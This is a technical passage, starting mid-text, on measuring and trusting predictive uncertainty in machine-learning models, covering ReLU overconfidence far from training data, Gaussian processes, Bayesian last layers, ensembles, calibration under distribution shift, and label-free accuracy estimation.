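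The interval score avoids this. For an interval with intended coverage $1-\alpha$, the score is the interval's width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the correct intervals have an average score of 0.98 and the useless ones 1.65. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) also prefers a score of this type to the CWC. The ENCE is a reasonable diagnostic if it uses the same bins for every model and is reported with a proper score, but the case for choosing models by the CWC is weak.

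### Four complementary scores in the 2026 Danish challenge

The Technical University of Denmark combined four measures in its wildlife challenge, which had 57 species classes. The ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, measured only calibration, and the misclassification AUROC measured only ranking. NLL and the Brier score depended on both. The organisers ranked the teams on each measure, converted the ranks to points and added up the points (a Borda count).

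They warned entrants that the ECE is easy to exploit, because a model that gives every species a probability of 1/57 is "perfectly calibrated and perfectly useless". Strictly, such a model is calibrated only if the species it picks makes up 1/57 of the pictures, and a few species dominate this dataset. A model that gave each species its overall frequency for every picture would be calibrated but useless.

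An invented leaderboard in the organisers' slides shows how the measures can disagree:

| Team | ECE | NLL | Brier score | AUROC | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.031 | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 6 |
| B | 0.024 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 4 |
| A | 0.161 | 1.66 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 2 |

Team A's model is the best at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, but it comes last because its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Calibration affects three of the four measures, so it counts for more in the total than ranking does. The points also ignore the size of each lead. Team B's ECE is only 0.007 lower than team C's, but this earns as much credit as a far larger lead would. Team A's model may be the most promising to develop further, because a single temperature might correct much of its miscalibration, whereas team B would have to change which pictures its model assigns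 high uncertainty to.

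## Why an accurate model can be overconfident far from its training data

NMSE, NLL and calibration error are all computed on test cases, and the usual test set comes from the same source as the training data. If $p(x)$ is the density of inputs at that source and $L(x)$ is the model's expected loss at input $x$, the expected test score is

$$\int L(x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Where $p(x)$ is zero, the model can output anything without changing its score. Training does not constrain these outputs either, because the loss it minimises is an average over the training cases.

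Where $p(x)$ is small but not zero, a test set can reveal a fault only if it contains a case from that region. Suppose one case in 1,000 comes from a region where the model's errors are 30 times its predicted standard deviation. Each of these cases adds 450 to the total NLL, so the region raises the expected NLL per case by 0.45. But 37% of test sets with 1,000 cases will contain no case from this region, so their scores will not reflect the problem.

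*Exactness at Inference* (2026) illustrates this by fitting small neural networks to the curve $y=x^2$ at evenly spaced points between −3 and 3. Each network's output is made of straight segments joined at breakpoints. With more data, the number of breakpoints hardly changed but their positions improved, and the error fell by almost a factor of ten. Beyond ±3 there are no data to produce further breakpoints, so the last segment extends indefinitely.

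If that piece has the same slope as the curve at the edge, which is 6, it reaches 51 at $x=10$, while the curve reaches 100. In units that give the training targets a variance of 1, the error is about 18. A model that always gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in these units would be wrong by more than 180 standard deviations, however good its NLL between −3 and 3.

### Why confidence rises with distance in ReLU networks

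The straight pieces come from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built from such units become almost certain of some class far from the data, in almost every direction. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, and the proof has four steps:

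1. At any input, each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the class scores are affine functions of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line, which cannot leave a convex region and return to it. As there are finitely many regions, the line enters a last one and stays there.
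3. In this region, class $k$ has the score $\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The lead of the top class $k^*$ over another class $l$ is $\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_l)^\top x+a_{k^*}-a_l$, which grows linearly with $\alpha$.
4. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives the top class

$$P(k^*)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k^*}e^{-(\text{lead over } l)}}.$$

As every lead grows, this probability approaches 1.

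The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same $v$ in any region. Two such classes could stay tied for the highest probability, at about 1/2 each, however far the input moves from the training data. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output were constant.

For example, suppose a model has a single input $x$ and two classes. The training inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the first class's score exceeds the second's by $0.5x$. The table shows the resulting confidence and how dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ changes it.

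| $x$ | Lead | Confidence | With $T=2$ | With $T=9.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 100 | over 0.99999 | over 0.99999 | 0.99998 |

No training case supports the increase in predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.99995. If the classifier is right only half the time at $x=20$, its expected NLL there is about 5, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5.

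A fixed temperature only changes the distance at which the model reaches a given confidence. With $T=2$, that distance doubles. A temperature of 9.1 lowers the confidence at $x=20$ to 0.75, but it also lowers the confidence at $x=2$ to 0.53, where the data may well have justified 0.73. At $x=200$ the model is still almost certain. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the most distant inputs get the highest confidence.

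### Images and other bounded inputs

The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled from 0 to 1. To test how much of the problem remains, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. After they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the images with the MNIST network and 99.9% with the CIFAR-10 network.

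They also measured the average confidence on images that nobody had manipulated in this way:

| Training images | Test images from the same set | Similar images | Unrelated images | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.99 | 0.82 (letters) | 0.65 (clothing) | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.76 (CIFAR-100) | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.56 (CIFAR-10) | 0.57 (house numbers) | 0.61 |

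Almost none of the images in the last three columns belong to a class the network could choose, apart from an occasional letter that looks like a digit. If the network gave every class equal probability, its confidence would be 0.10 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred.

These figures are far too high, but they are not close to 1, and they are lower than on the familiar images. Confidence therefore helps distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but not well enough to filter them reliably. A threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers. But when Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to raise the network's confidence, the average confidence was 1.000 for every network with ordinary training.

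### What a learned variance does outside the data

A regression network that learns its variance can still be overconfident far from its training data, even though it can predict a wider spread where its predictions are poor. It computes the variance with the same kind of units as the mean. Beyond the last breakpoint, the number that determines the variance also follows a straight line, and the resulting variance depends on how the programmer made it positive.

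The network often outputs the logarithm of the variance. Suppose the predicted variance is 0.04 at the edge of the data and its logarithm falls by 0.5 per unit of distance. Ten units further out, the predicted variance is 0.0003, and the standard deviation has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.016. If the logarithm rose at the same rate instead, the variance would be 5.9. The slope depends on how the noise changed near the edge, not on the lack of data beyond it.

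*Reliable Neural Networks for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (Tohme, Vanslette and Youcef-Toumi, 2021) uses a sigmoid function to keep the variance between 0 and 1, with training targets scaled to the same range. This rules out very large variances but not variances near zero. Whichever function is used, the learned variance estimates the noise, and outside the training data it only extrapolates the noise pattern found within it.

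### Models that return to a prior

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs $x_i$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_i w_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}.$$

Far from all training inputs, every bump is close to zero. The scores are then nearly equal and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

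$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}.$$

With two classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this distance is 2.5. Weights ten times as large would increase it only to 2.9.

Gaussian processes behave similarly if their kernel fades with distance. A common kernel is $k(x,x')=c^2e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where the amplitude $c$ sets how far the function strays from its prior mean and the length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it can change. At a new input $x_*$, the variance of the function is

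$$c^2-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*.$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ contains those between $x_*$ and the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Far from the data, $k_*$ approaches zero, so the variance returns to $c^2$ and the mean to the prior mean. With a single noise-free observation and $c=1$, the standard deviation is 0.80 at a distance of one length-scale and 0.99 at two.

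The formula for a Gaussian process's predictive spread does not include the outcomes, so once the settings are fixed, the spread widens with distance from the training data however well or badly the model fits. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021) gives this behaviour as one of two reasons why people who needed predictive uncertainty traditionally chose Gaussian processes. The other is that experts can tune the length-scale and amplitude to suit the problem.

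But the prior can be wrong too. For the curve $y=x^2$, with a prior that matches the mean and variance of the training targets, the Gaussian process predicts 3 with a standard deviation of 2.7 far from the training data. At $x=10$ the true value is 100, which is 36 standard deviations away. The Gaussian process still has a far better NLL than the network with a constant spread of 0.1, because its spread is wider, but its point prediction of 3 is worse than the straight line's 51. Returning to the prior suits a target that stays within its usual range, but not one whose trend continues.

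The model also stays too confident if its length-scale is too long, because it treats distant inputs as close to the data. With a periodic kernel, its predictions never return to the prior, because it treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as the same input. This works well if a wave continues beyond the training data, but can make the model overconfident if the wave stops. In classification, equal probabilities are a poor prior if one class makes up 90% of the distant cases.

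### A Gaussian distribution over the last layer

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) attribute overconfidence far from the training data to using a single value for each weight. They show that, for two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below a limit.

Let $\phi$ be the vector of features that the last layer receives, and let its weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The score then has mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. Averaging the probability over the possible weights gives approximately $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

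$$z=\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}.$$

Far from the data, the features grow linearly with distance. So do the numerator and the square root, and their ratio approaches a constant.

In the example with a lead of $0.5x$, suppose the slope has a standard deviation of 0.5. The confidence is then 0.70 at $x=2$, 0.82 at $x=10$ and 0.83 at $x=20$, and never exceeds 0.832. Raising the standard deviation to 2 lowers the limit to 0.60, but it also lowers the confidence at $x=2$ to 0.59. The limit depends on the covariance, and a limit below 1 does not guarantee calibration, because a confidence of 0.83 is still too high for a model that is right half the time.

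Kristiadi and colleagues obtain the covariance with a Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training objective. This requires no retraining, and with two classes it leaves every predicted class unchanged, because $z$ has the same sign as the original score. The prior variance of the weights must still be chosen, and raising it lowers confidence everywhere. Ordinary validation data cannot determine its value, because they also lie close to the training data, so Kristiadi and colleagues also used images of random noise and preferred values that made the network uncertain about them.

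On two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart, average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, but confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The proof covers only two classes, and experimental results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for the full CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 99.9% for the MNIST network. An approximation over all layers reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but took 21.5 seconds to predict the test set instead of 0.9.

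The benefit was smaller on real but unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers was 62.5% originally, 54.6% with temperature scaling and 45.9% with the Bayesian last layer. Kristiadi and colleagues also trained networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer. The CIFAR-10 version's confidence was 56.5% on distant noise but 77.9% on photographs from the LSUN scene collection, slightly more than the ordinary network's 74.5%. The Gaussian process measures distance between features rather than between images, and the earlier layers can give an unfamiliar photograph features close to those of a familiar one.

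### How deep ensembles behave far from the data

Tohme and colleagues explain that the networks in a deep ensemble converge to different solutions, whose predictions are similar where there are training data and differ elsewhere. These differences widen the combined distribution.

The ReLU theorem implies a limit on how much ensembling can help a classifier. Far from the training data, each network gives one class a probability of nearly 1, so the ensemble's probability for a class approaches the fraction of networks that predict it. If three of five networks predict the same class, the ensemble's confidence is about 0.6. Nothing in the method prevents all five from predicting the same class, and then the confidence is nearly 1.

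In regression, the networks continue along different straight lines, so their predictions spread apart with distance, but they can still share an error. Suppose three networks have learned $y=x^2$ up to $x=3$ and continue with slopes of 5.7, 6.0 and 6.2. At $x=10$ they predict 48.9, 51.0 and 52.4, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The true value is 100, about 34 of these standard deviations from their mean, so the ensemble is overconfident unless the networks' own predicted variances are large.

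Tohme and colleagues tested ensembles of five networks on unusual inputs. They used an algorithm to hold out the 10% of each dataset with the most isolated inputs, and trained on the rest. For yacht hull resistance, the ensemble's NLL was 3.95, compared with a published 1.18 for random splits. For wine quality, the figures were 3.15 and 0.94. For power plant output, they were 2.82 and 2.79, so unusual inputs do not always make NLL much worse. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed.

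The proposed training loss uses the predicted probability of a small interval around the outcome, instead of the density at the outcome, which favours wider spreads. On the unusual cases, models trained with this loss had a better NLL than the deep ensemble on six of nine datasets, including the yacht data, where their NLL was 1.83. On random splits, their NLL was worse than the ensemble's on all nine.

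### Training on distant inputs

One can also train the network to be uncertain about inputs that belong to no class, instead of relying on disagreement. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised high confidence on them. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible.

For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 and on noise from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The error rate on ordinary test images fell slightly, from 8.9% to 8.4%. But confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs, stayed at 0.76, so training on noise did little to reduce confidence on images that resemble the network's own classes. The theorem also still applies. Multiplying noise images by a large enough factor produced a confidence of 99.9%,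 though the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) used noise multiplied by 10,000 to test methods that train on real, unrelated photographs. For CIFAR-10 networks, they chose thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images. With outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class equal probability on the unrelated photographs, the threshold also accepted 100% of the distant noise.

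PreLoad adds a class for unfamiliar inputs, whose score is a sum of squared features with positive weights, plus a constant. This score grows quadratically with distance from the training data, while the other scores grow linearly, so it eventually becomes the largest. If the first class scores $0.5x$ at distance $x$, the second scores zero and the extra class scores $0.02x^2$, the first class still has a probability of 0.88 at $x=20$ but only about 0.000006 at $x=40$. The proof guarantees that the extra class has the highest score far enough from the training data, but not immediately outside it. At the distances in between, PreLoad relies on training with unrelated photographs.

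PreLoad accepted none of the distant noise. It accepted 6.0% of the images in six more realistic unfamiliar sets, on average, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training and 11.7% for outlier exposure. A method that fits Gaussian distributions to the network's features also accepted none of the distant noise, but it accepted 38.0% of the realistic images. Rejecting distant noise is therefore weak evidence that a method will reject unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data.

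Rashid and colleagues also point out that the extreme form of this problem, in which confidence gets arbitrarily close to 1, cannot arise in networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size, which puts an upper limit on the scores. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have normalisation of this kind. Their confidence can still be very high, since with two classes, a score that is 10 higher than the other already gives a confidence of 0.99995.

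### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to make uncertainty depend on distance from the training data without retraining the network or running it many times. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear $\ell^2$-regularized least squares*, derive a confidence bound for the prediction at any test input. The bound depends on how similar the input is to the training data, measured in the model's own features, and becomes very large for inputs far from that data. In their experiments, it had a better trade-off between coverage and width than bootstrapping. The bound applies to models trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights, so it does not automatically extend to classifiers.

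In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) attach Gaussian processes to units inside a trained network. They run the training inputs through the network once and store the values that reach the chosen units. Each unit's usual output becomes the mean of a Gaussian process, so the point predictions do not change. The variance rises as the incoming values move away from the stored ones. They use simple formulas to carry this variance through the remaining layers.

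On ordinary test sets from three regression datasets, this method, called GAPA, had the best NLL of the methods compared. On taxi journey data, it scored 3.11, against 3.63 for an ensemble and 3.78 for the original network. When Bergna and colleagues rotated images of digits and clothing by increasing angles, GAPA had a lower NLL than most of the alternatives at large angles. They also attached it to the language model Llama 3.2 3B to distinguish Wikipedia text from other web text. With at least about 1,000 stored points, GAPA separated the two better than the model's own probabilities did at any single temperature, even one chosen on the test data.

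The GAPA paper names the memory needed for the stored values as the main limitation. Another limitation is that the kernel fades with distance, so the added variance levels off at a fixed amount. In a ReLU network without normalisation, the lead of the top class keeps growing with distance. The numerator in the formula for $z$ then increases while the denominator stays bounded, so confidence still approaches 1. GAPA can delay this overconfidence, but it cannot prevent it in the limit.

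### Calibration under increasing shift

Most distribution shifts in practice, such as a dirty camera lens or a change in customers' habits, are milder than noise multiplied by 2,000. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods under such shifts, in what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale study of this kind. They tested classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. They distorted the images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each.

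The table shows the ECE across the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

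Accuracy and calibration worsened with increasing shift for every method, and good calibration on the ordinary test set usually did not carry over to the distorted ones. The temperature used for scaling was fitted on undistorted validation images, so it corrected the overconfidence on those images but too little of it on distorted ones. The ensembles were the most robust. They also had the highest accuracy under shift, which explains part of their better NLL (a median of 0.65 on distorted CIFAR-10, against 1.12 for the ordinary network). Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage.

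The results for the advertisements were less consistent. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift by replacing categories with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble had the best NLL and Brier score, but its ECE was 0.100, while dropout had the lowest at 0.085. On handwritten digits, variational inference, which learns an approximate distribution over the weights, had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under severe shift. However, variational inference was hard to train on larger problems.

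Making the last layer Bayesian is evidently not enough in itself, since dropout and variational inference applied only to that layer did worse than the ordinary network on distorted images. Kristiadi and colleagues succeeded with a Bayesian last layer a year later, but they used a different approximation, tuned it on noise, and tested it on unfamiliar classes rather than distorted versions of familiar ones.

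Later experiments support the general warning, but the best method varied between tests. When Rashid and colleagues repeated the test on distorted CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network's ECE again rose the most, and outlier exposure had the lowest ECE. On rotated digits, a version of PreLoad did best beyond 30 degrees. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) argues that testing on artificial distortions is not enough and that methods need closer study under natural shifts, for example in networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models.

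### Tests that remove a middle band of the data

Data can also be missing between two well-covered regions, where neither the ReLU theorem nor a test on distant noise applies. To test a model's uncertainty in such a gap, researchers remove a band from the middle of a dataset, train on the data on both sides and test on the band. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) sorts the cases by one input and removes the middle third. It does this only for inputs strongly correlated with the target, because a gap in an irrelevant input need not make predictions less certain.

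*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced such splits for standard regression datasets. It found that mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, gave about the same uncertainty inside the gap as next to the data. Predictions can fit the data on both sides and still vary in between only if the weights change together, so that their effects cancel where there are data. Independent weights cannot do this, so any extra variation in them also worsens the fit on both sides.

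Only one method in that comparison, a Laplace approximation, did well on ordinary splits and avoided catastrophic results on every gap split. It replaces the network with a linear function of its weights near their trained values. On three of the datasets, a network with a single value for each weight was competitive with the Bayesian methods, so a gap doesn't always hurt. However, *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) reports that both this kind of network and variational inference failed completely on ship propulsion data.

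Lorsung warns against using log likelihood alone to judge how a model handles a gap in its training data. A good score in the gap shows that the predicted spread suited the errors, but not that the model became less certain because data were missing. If the true function runs smoothly through the gap, a model that widens its spread there, which is what the test is meant to detect, can score worse than an equally accurate model that doesn't. So Lorsung also reports the ratio of epistemic uncertainty inside the gap to that outside it. A ratio near 1 shows that the model is about as certain inside the gap as outside, even if its likelihood is good, but a high ratio does not prove that the spread is the right size.

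## When a model's confidence deserves more trust than its accuracy

Suppose a classifier was right on 74% of its test cases, and it assigns a probability of 0.98 to its answer on a new case. Either number could be used to estimate the chance that this answer is right. The accuracy is an average over past cases, so it gives the same estimate for every new case, whereas the confidence is specific to this case but may be wrong.

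Under the Brier score, using the accuracy $a$ as the confidence for every case has an expected score of $a(1-a)$, which is the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. The model's stated confidence is therefore a better guide than its accuracy when its resolution exceeds its miscalibration, meaning that the success rate varies between levels of confidence by more than the stated confidence deviates from it. For example, suppose a model states a confidence of 0.5 on half of the cases and 0.98 on the other half, and both match its success rates. Its accuracy is 74%. Using the accuracy for every case gives a Brier score of 0.192, and using the stated confidence gives 0.135.

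### Four premises behind relying on confidence

The argument for relying on stated confidence has four premises:

1. The confidence was calibrated on held-out cases.
2. The new case resembles those cases, in the sense that it comes from the same source.
3. Calibration also holds within any subgroup to which the user knows the case belongs.
4. The confidence varies between cases, and the success rate varies with it.

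The first three make the stated confidence the right probability for this case, given what the user knows, and the fourth makes that confidence more informative than the model's accuracy.

**Calibration on held-out cases.** Suppose a classifier gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.99 but gets only 70% of them right, and gives the other half 0.90 but gets only 60% right. Its confidence ranks the two halves correctly, but its Brier score is 0.312, worse than the 0.228 it would get by using its overall accuracy of 65% as the confidence for every case. Recalibrating the confidences to 0.70 and 0.60 would lower the score to 0.225, slightly better than using the accuracy.

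A model's confidence can fail on unfamiliar or distorted inputs, as the ReLU theorem and the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues showed, but it can also fail over a few months of ordinary use. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports on a model trained on January data from the messaging service Telegram and applied to later months without retraining. In January, the stated confidences implied an average error rate of 21.2%, and the actual rate was 13.4%. In May, they implied 24.2%, but the actual rate was 34.6%. Anyone watching only the confidence would have expected 3 more errors per 100 cases in May than in January, but there were about 21 more.

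Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 95% of cases in a large group and 45% in a small one. If the small group makes up a tenth of all cases, the overall accuracy is 90% and the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. But its answer for a case in the small group is more likely to be wrong than right.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case of this kind. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

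Rare classes cause a similar problem. A model trained on unbalanced data often mistakes rare classes for common ones but seldom the reverse, so many of its predictions of common classes are wrong, while its predictions of rare classes are usually right. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) found that using a single temperature for all classes can match average confidence to overall accuracy while leaving predictions of common classes overconfident and those of rare classes underconfident.

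A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is calibrated, like the constant rain forecast. But its confidence only repeats the accuracy, so it cannot help a user decide which answers to check.

### Three test cases

A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 50% on every toss of a fair coin has an accuracy of 50% and an NLL of 0.69. Nobody can do better on either score. The stated probability is right for every toss, so the low accuracy is no reason to distrust it. But the probability is no better a guide than the accuracy, because both are 50%.

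Accuracy deserves more trust than confidence when a classifier is right 99% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 1. Its calibration error is only 0.01, which looks excellent, but over 10,000 decisions its stated confidence implies no errors, when the user should expect about 100. Its NLL becomes infinite at the first error, while a constant probability of 0.99 would score 0.056. Neither the accuracy nor the confidence shows which answers are wrong.

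The third test compares two regression models that both had an NMSE of 0.04 on familiar data and correctly predicted a standard deviation of 0.2 there. In an unfamiliar region, where the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, both models always predict a mean of 0. One model's predicted standard deviation rises to 1, as a Gaussian process's can when it returns to its prior, while the other's stays at 0.2.

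| Model | NMSE, familiar data | NLL, familiar data | NMSE, unfamiliar region | NLL, unfamiliar region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread widens to 1 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Spread stays at 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 1 | 11.8 |

Both models' point predictions are equally useless in the unfamiliar region, and the earlier NMSE of 0.04 does not indicate this for either model. The widened spread does, before anyone has seen an outcome. Suppose the user follows the rule that Schneider and colleagues analysed and accepts a prediction only if its stated variance is at most the penalty for abstaining. If that penalty is 0.1, the user rejects the predictions with the wide spread and loses 0.1 per case, but accepts those with the narrow spread and loses 1 per case on average.

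No test on familiar data could have told these models apart. To trust the spread elsewhere, we need either test cases from the new region or a reason to believe that the spread widens by the right amount there.

### Using confidence to estimate accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated on new data, its average confidence there equals its expected accuracy, because the two agree at every level of confidence. Average confidence could therefore provide an estimate of accuracy before anyone has labelled the new cases. For example, a hospital could estimate how well an X-ray classifier from elsewhere will work on its own patients.

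Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this with twelve kinds of image classifier trained on ImageNet and six test sets with natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence to estimate accuracy reduced the error to 9.2 points, which remained because the networks were overconfident.

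Their alternative, the difference of confidences, uses only the change in average confidence:

$$\text{estimated accuracy}=\text{old accuracy}-(\text{old average confidence}-\text{new average confidence}).$$

For example, if a model has 76% accuracy and 82% average confidence on validation data, and its average confidence falls to 65% on new data, its estimated accuracy on the new data is 59%. The formula assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount on both datasets. Its estimates were off by 7.2 percentage points on average. Fitting a linear relation between the drop in confidence and the drop in accuracy on artificially distorted images reduced the average error to 5.0 points.

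This fitted version still failed badly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen to be hard for ImageNet classifiers. Its average error there was 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence. Fitting the relation on natural shifts instead reduced the error to 29.3 points, which is still far too large for deciding whether to use the model.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. They choose a threshold so that the share of validation cases with confidence above it equals the validation accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on those cases. If 800 of 1,000 validation answers are right and 800 have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 620 of 1,000 new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 62%.

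The table shows the average error of each method in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have broad classes, each made up of several narrower ImageNet classes. The rows marked "new subtypes" use images from narrower classes that were absent from training.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
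| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, artificial distortions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

Thresholded confidence is the most accurate method in every row, but its average error on new subtypes is still large, at 14 to 20 points. The method works without calibrated probabilities as long as the share of cases below its threshold still matches the model's error rate after the shift. Garg and colleagues proved that this holds in a simple model with one reliable feature and one that happens to correlate with the label, when only the strength of that correlation changes. If the reliable feature's range shrinks instead, the method overestimates accuracy.

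Newer comparisons also find that how good these estimates are depends on the model. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve label-free scores by how closely each followed true accuracy across many shifted test sets. On distorted ImageNet images, the difference of confidences had an $R^2$ of 0.970 for a vision transformer but 0.543 for ConvNeXt.

The most consistent score in that comparison, the nuclear norm, combines confidence with how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. Measuring the spread helps because a model can assign most shifted images to a few classes and remain confident about them. The nuclear norm had an $R^2$ of 0.967 for ConvNeXt, but it became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, while average confidence still worked well. A high $R^2$ shows only that the score and the accuracy lie near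 a straight line, and fitting that line to estimate accuracy requires labelled data from other shifts.

Li and colleagues addressed rare classes by fitting separate calibration settings for each predicted class and averaging several confidence scores. Across three image classification tasks, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy to 3.09 points, from 4.86 for the best existing method. They chose a different combination of scores for each task and measure, so a user who has to choose in advance may do worse. When the new data contained only the two rarest of ten classes, class-specific settings alone reduced the error only from 27.0 points to 21.7.

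Average confidence, the difference of confidences and thresholded confidence are still standard baselines. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), for example, compares its own methods with all three.

### Why no estimate can work for every shift

Unlabelled data show how the inputs have changed, but not how their relationship to the labels has. Garg and colleagues proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on the new data can be determined only if further assumptions uniquely determine that relationship. For example, two hospitals could have identical scans but opposite labels, so that a model with 90% accuracy at one has 10% at the other. Any method that uses only the scans and the model's outputs must give the same estimate for both hospitals, so it is wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them.

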